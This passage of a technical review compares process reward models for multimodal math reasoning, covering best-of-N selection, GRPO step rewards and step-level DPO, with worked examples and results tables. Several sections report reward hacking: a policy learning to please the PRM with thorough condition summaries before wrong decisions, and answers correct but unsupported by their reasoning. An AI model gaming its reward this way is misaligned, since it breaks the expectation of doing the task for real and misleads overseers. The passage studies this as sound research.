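Here r̂ₘ and r̂ₙ are the predicted success rates of two candidates, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss applies only when candidate m's measured success rate is more than 0.3 above candidate n's. Removing this loss lowers accuracy modestly, by 0.4 points with greedy search and 1.4 points with the shrinking beam.

The PRM works best on solutions like those it was trained on. Qwen2-VL-7B reached 62.3% when guided by a PRM trained only on its own solutions, and 61.1% with one trained only on solutions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The full PRM still added 3.0 points for InternVL2-8B, which contributed no training data.

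### The limits of selection

No selection method can find a correct solution if the policy model hasn't written one. When correct solutions are rare, sampling more solutions makes it more likely that at least one is correct, unless the model misreads the figure every time.

More samples help most on hard questions. In *MM-PRM*, sampling 16 solutions instead of two raised accuracy from 38.6% to 42.8% on school problems, with little improvement beyond eight. On the harder OlympiadBench problems, accuracy rose more steadily, from 18.4% to 24.0%.

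A higher temperature makes the solutions more varied but each one less accurate. When VisualPRM chose among eight solutions, accuracy was 40.5% at a temperature of 0.3, 41.1% at 0.7, 40.9% at 1.0 and 38.6% at 1.3.

Current scorers gain far less than a perfect scorer would. On the free-form problems in Ghasemlou's evaluation, choosing a correct solution whenever at least one of the eight was correct would have added 25.57 points, while weighted voting added about a fifth of that. This upper limit is misleadingly high on multiple-choice questions, because eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time.

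The training problems often resemble the test problems, which may inflate the gains. Ong and colleagues point out that VisualPRM's training data includes advanced mathematics datasets similar to its benchmarks. The training and test data for their own PRMs overlap in a similar way on abstract puzzles. Hu and colleagues took training questions from ChartQA and M3CoT, a set of multi-step science and common-sense questions, and also tested on both. Qwen2-VL-7B's largest gain in their tests, 14.5 points, was on M3CoT. A developer with a different kind of problem, such as engineering drawings, should expect smaller gains until tests show otherwise.

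Most of the policy models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest are from the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 families, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. VisualPRM's gains are smaller for the two largest InternVL2.5 models than for the 8-billion-parameter one, and Ong and colleagues' PRMs no longer beat voting when the policy model is Gemma3-27B. A scorer with 7 or 8 billion parameters would probably add even less to a much stronger policy model. Newer scorers may offset this, since VRPRM's larger gains came from a newer base model. However, those tests also used InternVL2.5 as the policy model.

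## Using step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the policy model itself, so that even a single answer is more likely to be right. A PRM also has to improve on a stronger baseline in training, because developers can check answers exactly against reference answers. The alternatives in selection, majority voting and ORMs, can only estimate which answers are correct.

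### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

In GRPO, each solution i in a group of solutions to the same question gets a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of every token in a solution with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in a solution with a negative advantage. To keep the updates small, clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, and a penalty helps keep the model close to its starting point.

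Suppose two of four solutions to the triangle question end in 25π. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If one of the two that end in 25π is candidate A and the other swaps the two legs, both get an advantage of 1, so training reinforces the misreading as strongly as the correct reading. If all four solutions get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

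Training a model only on outcome rewards can make it reach correct answers through unsound reasoning more often. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but according to a judge model, the share of all answers that were correct but unsupported by their reasoning also rose, from 1.7% to 6.2%. In one example, the solution derives −11 and then reports the correct answer, 10. If such answers are counted as incorrect, accuracy barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%.

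### Adding step scores to the reward

The obvious remedy is to add the PRM's scores to the outcome reward. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* describes two ways of doing this with URSA's PRM. One adds a solution's mean step score to its outcome reward. The other gives each step t its own advantage:

Aₜ = sₜ × P + O

Here sₜ is the step's score, O is the ordinary advantage from the outcome rewards, and P is the advantage calculated from the solutions' mean step scores.

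Both variants had lower accuracy than plain GRPO on 500 test questions, and their solutions became shorter, with fewer steps. URSA's developers identify two causes. One is reward hacking, in which the policy model raises its reward without getting better at the task. The model learned to start with a thorough account of the given conditions, which the PRM scored highly, but then made a wrong decision based on that account.

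The other cause is a length bias from the PRM's labels. Because URSA's labels count every step after the first error as incorrect, the PRM learns to score late steps lower. Suppose the six steps of a correct solution score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, for a mean of 0.825. A solution that jumps to the same answer after the first three steps has a mean of 0.90.

GRPO can greatly magnify this difference. If a group contains two solutions of each kind, the rewards are 1.825 and 1.90. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages become −1 and 1, the same gap as between wrong and right answers in the earlier example. Once the policy model reliably solves a question, the PRM's biases can therefore supply the whole training signal for that question. The same can happen when every solution in a group is wrong.

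In the variant with step-level advantages, the first term of the formula can also penalize correct steps more than faulty ones. Suppose candidate C's steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and its mean score is one standard deviation below the group's, so P is −1. The first term is then −0.95, −0.90, −0.05 and −0.05, so the two correct steps receive nearly all of the penalty and the faulty third step almost none. Because of this flaw, the variant's failure is weak evidence against step-level rewards in general.

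Jia and colleagues independently tested the simpler variant by adding the mean step score from the 7-billion-parameter PRM of Ong and colleagues to the outcome reward. They kept the training data and the eight solutions per question the same. Accuracy was 49.1%, 4.5 points lower than with the outcome reward alone and about the same as before training. With 2,500 test questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about one point, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the loss. The PRM did reduce correct answers with inconsistent reasoning from 6.2% to 2.3%.

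But adding a score isn't always harmful. The group had a text-only judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, rate each solution from 0 to 1 and added that rating to the outcome reward, which gave an accuracy of 53.8%. The problem therefore seems to lie partly in the PRM. Jia and colleagues suggest that training made the policy model's solutions less like those the PRM had learned from. The judge also had the advantage of reading the whole solution, including the final answer, before rating it.

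### Penalizing a sudden drop in the scores

URSA's developers looked for information from the PRM that stayed reliable during training. They found that its best-of-N choices and its ability to detect errors held up as the policy model changed, which suggested that comparisons between scores were more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Their method, PS-GRPO, uses only the largest relative drop between consecutive steps:

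δ = largest value of (sₜ − sₜ₊₁) / sₜ

A correct solution gets a reward of 1 if δ is below 0.3 and 0.5 otherwise. A wrong solution gets 0.

In an example from the URSA paper about tangents to a circle, the steps of a correct solution score 0.93, 0.95, 0.91, 0.93, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.88. The largest drop is 10%, so the solution would keep the full reward. Another solution misapplies a theorem at its fourth step, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.46, a drop of 49%. Its final answer is also wrong, so its reward would be 0. If it had reached the right answer by luck, its reward would be 0.5.

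The table shows how the penalty affects the advantages in a group of four.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, no penalty | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Two correct, one penalized | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |
| Two correct, both penalized | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Four correct, one penalized | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

In the second row, training still reinforces the penalized solution, but much less than the sound one. In the third row, the penalty halves both the distance of each reward from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. A PRM that flags every correct solution therefore gives the same update as plain GRPO.

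False alarms matter most on easy questions. In the last row, plain GRPO would leave the model unchanged, but PS-GRPO strongly discourages a correct solution. A smaller penalty wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink with it. More generally, training discourages a penalized correct solution whenever the group's mean reward is above 0.5.

The rule penalizes only a sharp drop in step scores, so it doesn't penalize the gradual decline that made long solutions score badly. But it can miss an error in the first step. If a solution starts by swapping the triangle's legs, a PRM trained on URSA's labels should score every step low, perhaps at 0.2. The scores then never drop, and the solution keeps its full reward.

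#### Results against plain GRPO

The developers trained URSA-8B on about 15,300 questions, with eight solutions per question. They had removed questions on which the model's eight trial solutions were all right or all wrong. GeoQA, shown in the table, is a set of geometry questions.

| Benchmark | URSA-8B | After PS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 45.7 | 50.9 |
| MathVision | 28.7 | 31.5 |
| MathVista-GPS | 81.7 | 83.2 |
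| WeMath | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| DynaMath | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| GeoQA | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Average | 54.7 | 58.2 |

The URSA paper reports a relative improvement of 6.8% for PS-GRPO and 3.1% for plain GRPO with the same data, settings and number of solutions. The averages in the table imply only 6.4% for PS-GRPO. Plain GRPO's 3.1% implies an average of about 56.4, so PS-GRPO leads by about 1.8 percentage points.

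The developers also varied the size of the penalty and the drop that triggers it.

| Reward for a penalized correct solution | Drop threshold | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 57.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 58.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 57.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 56.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 57.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 57.3 |

Treating penalized solutions as wrong removes the whole gain over plain GRPO. The other five settings average 57.6, about 1.2 points above plain GRPO. This may be a better estimate of the benefit than the main result of 1.8 points, because that result comes from the best of six settings tested on the same benchmarks.

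PS-GRPO also improved two other policy models, InternVL2.5-8B and MultiMath. After fine-tuning on URSA's solutions, their averages rose by 3.0 and 2.5 points. The paper gives no plain GRPO result for either model, so it is unknown how much the step scores contributed.

### Ranking the correct solutions

Jia and colleagues got their best results by having the judge rank all the correct solutions to a question at once, allowing ties. A solution's raw score is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half a win, and its bonus is that score minus the average.

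Suppose the judge ranks one of four correct solutions first, two tied for second and one last. Their raw scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the bonuses are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding these to the outcome reward gives 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong solutions stay at 0, so even the lowest-ranked correct solution gets a higher reward than any wrong one.

| Reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
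| Outcome only | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Outcome plus mean PRM score | 49.1 | 2.3 |
| Outcome plus separate judge ratings | 53.8 | 1.5 |
| Outcome plus ranking bonus | 55.9 | 1.2 |

Ranking solutions gives more consistent rewards than rating them separately. When the judge assessed the same solutions four times, the variance of the rewards was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate ratings. Ranking also takes one call to the judge per question instead of one per solution.

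This method rewards the quality of reasoning without a PRM or any step scores. Its advantage is that it detects gaps and contradictions in the text. But the judge has no access to the image, so it would probably accept a solution that swaps the triangle's legs but is otherwise consistent.

### Penalizing false claims about the image

Min and colleagues built Perceval, a PRM that looks only for perception errors. It compares a solution's visual claims with the image and returns the exact phrases that are false. During GRPO, the advantage of each token in those phrases changes from A to

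A′ = A − α|A|

with α = 0.1. A false phrase in a solution with an advantage of 1 gets 0.9, and one in a solution with an advantage of −1 gets −1.1. PS-GRPO reduces the reward for an entire solution, but Perceval leaves the correct steps alone. The penalty is mild, so if the swapped legs appear in a correct solution, training still reinforces the false phrase at 90% of full strength.

The table compares Perceval with plain GRPO on the same data, starting from Qwen2.5-VL models of two sizes.

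| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects) | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic visual tasks) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| MMStar (questions that need the image) | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (practical scenes) | 46.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA (street scenes and others) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
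| MathVision | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
| MathVista | 65.1 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Min and colleagues used Perceval only on perception questions and trained on mathematics questions with plain GRPO, so the gains on MathVision suggest that better image reading carries over to mathematics. But these gains amount to only a few questions. The MathVision scores are consistent with a 304-question subset, on which a three-point gain is nine questions. V* has only 191 images, and the gains there are six questions for the smaller model and four for the larger one.

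With a stronger penalty (α = 0.3), the 3B model did worse than plain GRPO on three of the four benchmarks tested, including V*, where it scored 78.5. Min and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty applies to whole phrases, including harmless words such as articles and prepositions.

They also looked for signs of reward hacking. The share of solutions that Perceval flagged fell at first and then levelled off. They argue that a continuing fall would have suggested that the policy model was learning to deceive the PRM. This is weak evidence, because errors that Perceval misses could become more common even while the flagged share stays level. Human checks of unflagged solutions at several points in training would be a better test.

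#### Making the reward depend on visual accuracy

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, judge the visual accuracy of the whole solution. Before training, Gemini lists the objects, relations and attributes in each image, and the group stores a reference solution for each question. During training, a text-only judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses the list to decide whether a new solution is more faithful to the image than the reference solution. If it is, V is 1, and otherwise V is 0. The reward is

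R = V × (0.9 × answer + 0.1 × format)

where "answer" and "format" are 1 if the final answer is correct and the solution follows the required format. A correct solution that loses the comparison gets nothing.

The next table compares PaLMR with plain GRPO on the same 4,700 training questions. HallusionBench tests models with visual illusions and misleading questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PaLMR | Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-VL-8B, PaLMR |
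|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 57.8 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| HallusionBench | 66.7 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| MathVerse, vision-only | 45.9 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| MMStar | 66.0 | 67.1 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| MathVista | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 78.3 |

The gains almost disappear with the newer model. Li, Yan and colleagues attribute this to the reference solutions, which came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If nearly every new solution beats its reference, V is almost always 1 and the method becomes plain GRPO. References from a stronger model might restore the benefit, but they don't test this. Model size alone doesn't seem to prevent gains, because PaLMR beat plain GRPO by an average of 1.6 points with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

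URSA lost its gain when it gave no reward to correct solutions that had been penalized, but PaLMR also withholds the reward and still improves. The difference may come from how well the solutions are judged. In a sample of 100 solutions, a Qwen3 judge comparing solutions agreed with people more than 88% of the time, and rating solutions separately was much less accurate.

How the judgment enters the reward seems to matter less. Li, Yan and colleagues also tried using V as a bonus for correct solutions and as one part of a weighted sum. Averaged over four benchmarks, the three versions scored between 61.4 and 61.9, compared with 61.0 for plain GRPO. All three also produced longer solutions than plain GRPO, because the model began by describing the image. URSA's step scores made solutions shorter.

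### Matching known intermediate results

Intermediate steps can be rewarded without a trained scorer. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) takes one solution per question from VisualPRM400K and keeps the results of the steps labelled correct. A program compares these with the results in the policy model's solution, allowing for different ways of writing the same number or expression. The results must match in order, and each reference result can match only once, so repeating a result earns no extra reward.

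If M is the share of the solution's steps that match, the reward for a correct, properly formatted solution is

R = 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.75 × M × 1.15

The 0.10 is for format and the 0.25 is for the correct answer. The factor of 1.15 applies if the last step's result agrees with the reported answer. A wrong solution receives at most the 0.10, however many steps match.

The rule can undervalue a sound solution that uses a different method. Suppose the reference lists the legs as 6 and 8, then gives the hypotenuse as 10, the radius as 5 and the area as 25π. A solution that calculates the squared radius directly, as (6² + 8²)/4 = 25, has three steps, two of which match, and gets a reward of 0.93. A solution that swaps the legs but otherwise follows the reference matches on three of four steps and gets 1.00. The reference results can also be wrong, since they are based on Monte Carlo labels.

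Li, Sun and Zhao report that Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters improved by an average of 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points across four benchmarks. The baselines are the original models, not the same models trained with an outcome reward. The procedure also includes fine-tuning on 5,000 solutions and practice in judging solutions and finding planted errors. Removing the planted errors lowers the 4B model's average from 64.4 to 63.0, and removing the judging practice lowers it to 63.5. They don't test a version without the step reward, so the step reward's contribution is unknown.

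### Using step scores on wrong solutions

PS-GRPO does not use the step scores of wrong solutions, although these scores could show which attempts came closest. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses them in text-only training. Its method, PROGRS, adds a weighted PRM score to each solution's advantage. If the solution is wrong, PROGRS first subtracts the mean PRM score of all the wrong solutions in the group from that solution's PRM score.

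In one of their examples, a fluent but wrong solution has a PRM score of 0.736, and the mean for the wrong solutions in its group is 0.643, so its bonus before weighting is only 0.093. The bonuses for the wrong solutions in a group always sum to zero, so the PRM can favour one wrong solution over another without favouring wrong solutions overall.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy model, with eight solutions per question. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO with an outcome reward.

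| Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| DAPO, outcome only | 68.4 |
| PROGRS without subtracting the mean | 67.8 |
| PROGRS without the penalty for unstable scores | 71.8 |
| PROGRS | 74.9 |

The penalty in the third row lowers a solution's PRM score if its step scores fluctuate sharply within a few steps. Unless the mean is subtracted, the PRM gives no benefit over the outcome reward, consistent with the failures of raw step scores in multimodal training.

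The gain may depend on the PRM being stronger than the policy model. The PRM has 7 billion parameters, almost five times as many as the policy model. When the policy model also had 7 billion parameters, PROGRS did better than the stronger outcome-only run on three benchmarks and worse on the other three. On problems from the AMC 2023 competition, it scored 57.0%, compared with 66.0% for the outcome-only run.

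### When step rewards beat an outcome reward

The next table gives the difference in average accuracy between each method and outcome-only training on the same data with the same number of solutions per question. StructReward is missing because it has no such baseline.

| Method | What it scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean PRM score added to the outcome reward | Steps | −4.5 |
| PS-GRPO | Drops between step scores | about +1.8 |
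| Perceval, 3B and 7B | Phrases about the image | +1.7 and +1.1 |
| PaLMR, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B | Whole solutions | +1.6 and +0.1 |
| Ranking correct solutions | Whole solutions | +2.3 |
| PROGRS, text-only, MATH-500 | Steps | +6.5 |

The averages cover different benchmarks, so small differences between rows mean little. In multimodal training, PS-GRPO is the only method here that used an ordinary PRM's step scores and beat plain GRPO. Ranking whole solutions produced a similar gain without a PRM. Step scores helped when used to adjust the rewards of solutions with the same outcome, but hurt performance when added directly to every solution's reward.

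A lead of one or two points from a single training run is also uncertain. Jia and colleagues report two outcome-only runs on the same training data that ended at 53.6% and 52.9%. When correct answers with inconsistent reasoning are excluded, they differ by 2.5 points.

None of these comparisons holds computation fixed, because the baseline doesn't run a scorer. PS-GRPO's PRM adds only about a quarter to the computation for generating solutions and training on them. It is about the same size as the policy model and scores all the steps in one run, which takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on the solution. Perceval probably adds more, since it writes an analysis of each solution.

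The large PRM in PROGRS roughly doubles the computation per solution, so an outcome-only run with 16 solutions per question is a fairer baseline. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report such a run, which scores 69.7% on MATH-500, still 5.2 points below PROGRS. The multimodal papers don't include a similar test, in which plain GRPO would use the scorer's share of the compute for more solutions or longer training.

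## Training on preferred and rejected steps instead

When a PRM supplies the rewards in GRPO, it has to score new solutions throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no scorer during training. Developers prepare pairs of texts in advance, one better and one worse, and training makes the policy model more likely to write the better one. Step-level DPO uses pairs of single steps. It still needs judgements about which step is better, and these often come from the same sources as a PRM's labels.

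### The loss on one pair

Let y⁺ be the preferred text, y⁻ the rejected text and x the context before them. The DPO loss is

margin = β × [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))]

loss = −log σ(margin)

Here π is the probability under the policy model, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy model from before training. The coefficient β sets how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss, and σ is the logistic function. In ordinary DPO, x is the image and question, and each y is a whole solution. In step-level DPO, x also includes the earlier steps, and each y is one possible next step.

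In the triangle example, suppose the solution so far has the correct legs and a hypotenuse of 10. The preferred next step is "radius 5" and the rejected one, from candidate C, is "radius 10". Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some updates, the log-ratios are +0.5 and −1.5, so "radius 5" is 1.65 times as likely as before and "radius 10" is 0.22 times as likely. With β = 0.4, the margin is 0.4 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.8 and the loss is about 0.37.

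Single-step pairs direct this correction at the mistake. If a developer pairs all of candidate A with all of candidate C, training also lowers the probability of C's first two steps, which are correct, unless A words them identically. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the motivation for Step-DPO, a 2024 text-only method that trains on the first wrong step and a correct replacement. Because such a pair stops at the first error, nobody has to decide whether candidate B's valid use of a misread length counts as correct.

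A weakness of the loss at either level is that it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −3 give the same loss of 0.37. With those values, "radius 5" has fallen to 37% of its original probability, and the model may have become more likely to write something worse than either step.

### Where the pairs come from

Developers can build pairs of preferred and rejected steps from PRM scores, tree-search values or a stronger model's judgements, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). They can also insert errors deliberately, as URSA's developers did for their PRM. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Step-Controlled DPO, which generates rejected examples with errors at chosen steps.

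Pairs made from sampled completions avoid one problem with hard labels. Suppose 12 of 16 completions succeed from the true statement that the legs are 6 and 8, and two succeed from candidate B's statement that they are 6 and 9. With a threshold of 0, both statements get a positive label, but a pair still ranks the true statement above candidate B's.

Other errors in sampled labels carry over to the preference pairs, including those from lucky guesses and misreadings that don't affect the answer. If the pairs come from a PRM that misreads the figure, DPO will train the policy model to repeat the misreading.

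### A reusable scorer or a set of pairs

A trained PRM can score solutions that didn't exist when its developers collected the labels. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used one 38-billion-parameter PRM to train two policy models. They also used it to choose among up to 64 solutions, and it beat majority voting on two benchmarks.

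DPO is simpler to run. The policy model doesn't have to generate solutions between updates, and the developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them. But a fixed set of pairs covers only the mistakes that its source models made or that someone inserted on purpose. As training changes the policy model, some of those mistakes become rare, and the model may start making new ones that no pair covers.

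The usual remedy is to collect new pairs periodically. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a text-only paper, trains on the best and worst candidates for the next step and collects new pairs in every cycle. But judging each new set again requires a judge, a PRM or more completions.

DPO does produce something like a scorer. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also text-only, treats the log-ratio between a trained policy and its reference as a process reward. In the example above, this reward would be higher for "radius 5" than for "radius 10". The scorer needs no extra training, but it shares the policy model's weaknesses. A policy model that consistently reads the 8 as a 9 is unlikely to penalize that reading.

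### Pairs of whole solutions

Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), an early multimodal method of this kind, used only whole solutions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, along with a dataset of about 3 million pairs. For questions with a checkable answer, they sampled several solutions from InternVL2 models and paired one that reached the reference answer with one that didn't.

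About 750,000 pairs come from questions without a clear reference answer. For these, the group kept the first half of a response and had the model finish it without seeing the image. They used the original as the preferred response and the new version as the rejected one. This method targets false claims about the image and needs no judge, but the original may also contain errors.

The group found that models trained with plain DPO could produce repetitive text and poor reasoning. MPO therefore adds two terms to the DPO loss. One rewards or penalizes each response on its own. The other is the ordinary loss for learning to write the preferred response, and it works directly against both the preferred and rejected responses becoming less likely.

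Before this training, writing out its reasoning lowered InternVL2-8B's accuracy on MathVista from 58.3% to 56.8%. The MPO version scored 67.0%.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* includes both versions in its main results, alongside URSA-8B before and after PS-GRPO. The gains look almost equal but come from different benchmarks.

| Benchmark | InternVL2-8B | Gain from MPO | URSA-8B's gain from PS-GRPO |
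|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 37.0 | +1.2 | +5.2 |
| MathVision | 18.4 | +3.9 | +2.8 |
| MathVista-GPS | 57.7 | +11.5 | +1.5 |
| WeMath | 44.9 | −0.5 | +7.1 |
| DynaMath | 39.7 | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| GeoQA | 52.8 | +3.1 | +2.1 |
| Average | 41.8 | +3.3 | +3.5 |

These averages can't show which method is better, because the starting models and training data differ. URSA-8B had already trained on about a million worked mathematics solutions and started at 81.7% on MathVista-GPS, where MPO gained most, so it had less room to improve there. MPO used millions of pairs from many fields, while PS-GRPO used about 15,000 mathematics questions.

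The same training recipe can produce very different gains on different base models. Chen, Lou and colleagues applied the same supervised training and DPO procedure to LLaVA-NeXt-8B and to InternVL2.5-MPO-8B, which had already been trained with MPO. Averaged over six benchmarks, supervised training added 8.7 points to the first model and 1.6 to the second. DPO then added another 3.4 and 2.4 points, respectively. A difference of a point or two between methods tested on different models could therefore be due entirely to the models.

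### Separate weights for description and reasoning

*Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides each solution into a description of the image and the reasoning that follows. Its method, fDPO, still pairs whole solutions but gives the two parts different coefficients in the loss.

Several VLMs write candidate solutions through a tree search, and as a group they give the description and the reasoning separate scores. The description score covers whether the objects exist, their properties are right and nothing is missing. The reasoning score covers logical coherence. For both scores, GPT-4o also checks each spatial claim against the image and an estimated depth map.

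Let Δ be the preferred solution's lead over the rejected one on a given part. The weight and coefficient for part s, which is either the description or the reasoning, are

wₛ = exp(λΔₛ) / (exp(λΔ_description) + exp(λΔ_reasoning))

βₛ = β × [1 + α(2wₛ − 1)]

The main settings are λ = 0.6 and α = 0.3. If the preferred solution leads by 0.5 on description and 2 on reasoning, the weights are 0.29 and 0.71. The coefficients are then 0.87β for the description and 1.13β for the reasoning, so training concentrates somewhat more on the reasoning.

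The adjustment can't reverse a preference. If the rejected solution has the better description, Δ for that part is negative, but its coefficient never falls below 0.7β, so training still favours the worse description, only less strongly. Pairing the descriptions and the reasoning separately would avoid this.

The next table gives accuracy on SpatialRGPT-Bench, a set of questions about spatial relations in images. The qualitative questions ask for comparisons, such as which object is taller, and the quantitative ones ask for distances, sizes and directions.

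| Training | Qualitative, 4B | Qualitative, 8B | Quantitative, 4B | Quantitative, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.4 | 79.7 | 30.7 | 37.1 |
| Standard DPO | 79.2 | 91.4 | 56.6 | 68.2 |
| fDPO | 87.3 | 95.5 | 66.8 | 77.3 |

For the 8B model, fDPO scores 4.1 points higher than standard DPO on qualitative questions and 9.1 points higher on quantitative ones. Standard DPO had already improved on supervised training by 11.7 and 31.1 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on fDPO's separate weights.

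Some of fDPO's lead may come from tuning, because the group tested values of α on the same benchmark. For the 4B model, standard DPO has an unweighted average of 57.9 over the six quantitative tasks. fDPO averages 61.8, 64.6, 67.8 and 66.8 with α at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Every setting beats standard DPO, so tuning α probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

Estimating a distance in a photograph is different from solving a geometry problem, and Shen and colleagues don't compare fDPO with reinforcement learning. Another method, *S2H-DPO* (2026), organizes its training by the difficulty of questions about several images, from questions about one specified image to searches across all of them. It doesn't address the problem of finding a wrong step.

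### The closest comparison with reinforcement learning

No published multimodal study seems to compare single-step DPO with PRM-guided reinforcement learning or selection on the same base model and data. Chen, Lou and colleagues come closest. They trained the same VLM with DPO and with GRPO, and used the same PRM for both, but their DPO pairs contain whole solutions rather than single steps.

They trained their PRM on 100,000 examples labelled with sampled completions and another 100,000 labelled by GPT-4o. For each DPO question, the policy model writes 16 solutions. The PRM scores the steps and the final answer, and the mean step score makes up 20% of the total by default. They then pair solutions whose totals differ by more than a threshold. After training on about 20,000 pairs, they sample new solutions from the updated model, for three rounds in all.

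| Training | Source of preferences or rewards | MathVista | MMStar | M3CoT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | None | 51.4 | 54.7 | 67.4 | 57.8 |
| DPO | Reference answers | 53.5 | 58.1 | 70.0 | 60.5 |
| DPO | PRM, answer score only | 53.1 | 57.3 | 69.7 | 60.0 |
| DPO | PRM, steps and answer | 54.7 | 58.9 | 71.7 | 61.8 |
| GRPO | Reference answers | 54.3 | 57.9 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
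| GRPO | PRM | 56.3 | 59.1 | 73.7 | 63.0 |

With the PRM, GRPO beats DPO by 1.6 points on MathVista, 0.2 on MMStar and 2.0 on M3CoT. Using PRM scores instead of reference answers raises average accuracy by 1.2 points with DPO and 1.8 with GRPO. The third and fourth rows give the clearest evidence for step scores because both use the same PRM. Adding step scores raises average accuracy by 1.7 points.

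The GRPO result also differs from the failures of raw step scores in the previous section. The PRM's size may help, since it has almost five times as many parameters as the policy model. If GRPO used the default weights, the final answer also makes up a large share of the total, which may limit reward hacking.

The comparison between DPO and GRPO is less certain, because GRPO's lead could come from using more computation. Chen, Lou and colleagues don't say whether the two methods used the same questions or the same amount of computation. GRPO ran for 100 updates with a batch size of 128 and five solutions per question, while DPO used about 60,000 pairs in total. The three rounds of DPO took about six hours on one server, but the paper gives no time for GRPO.

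The method of choosing pairs also affected the length of the model's reasoning. It grew longer in each round when reference answers were used to choose the pairs, but when the PRM was used, it first became shorter and then slowly lengthened, and final accuracy was higher. Shorter reasoning is therefore not always a sign of the length bias described in the URSA paper.

A fair test of step-level DPO would start from one VLM, one set of questions and one set of step labels. One run would turn the labels into step pairs for DPO, and another would use them to train a PRM for GRPO. Both would get the same total computation, including labeling and scoring. A third run could leave the VLM without further training and use the PRM for best-of-N selection, but this would require extra computation for every new question.

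### Using a PRM inside DPO

Text-only work shows that developers don't have to choose between the two approaches. In Full-Step-DPO, Xu and colleagues use a PRM both to choose pairs of solutions and to decide how strongly training should change each step. If rᵢ is the PRM's score for step i, the step's weight is

aᵢ = exp(γrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(γrⱼ) in a preferred solution

aᵢ = exp(−γrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−γrⱼ) in a rejected solution

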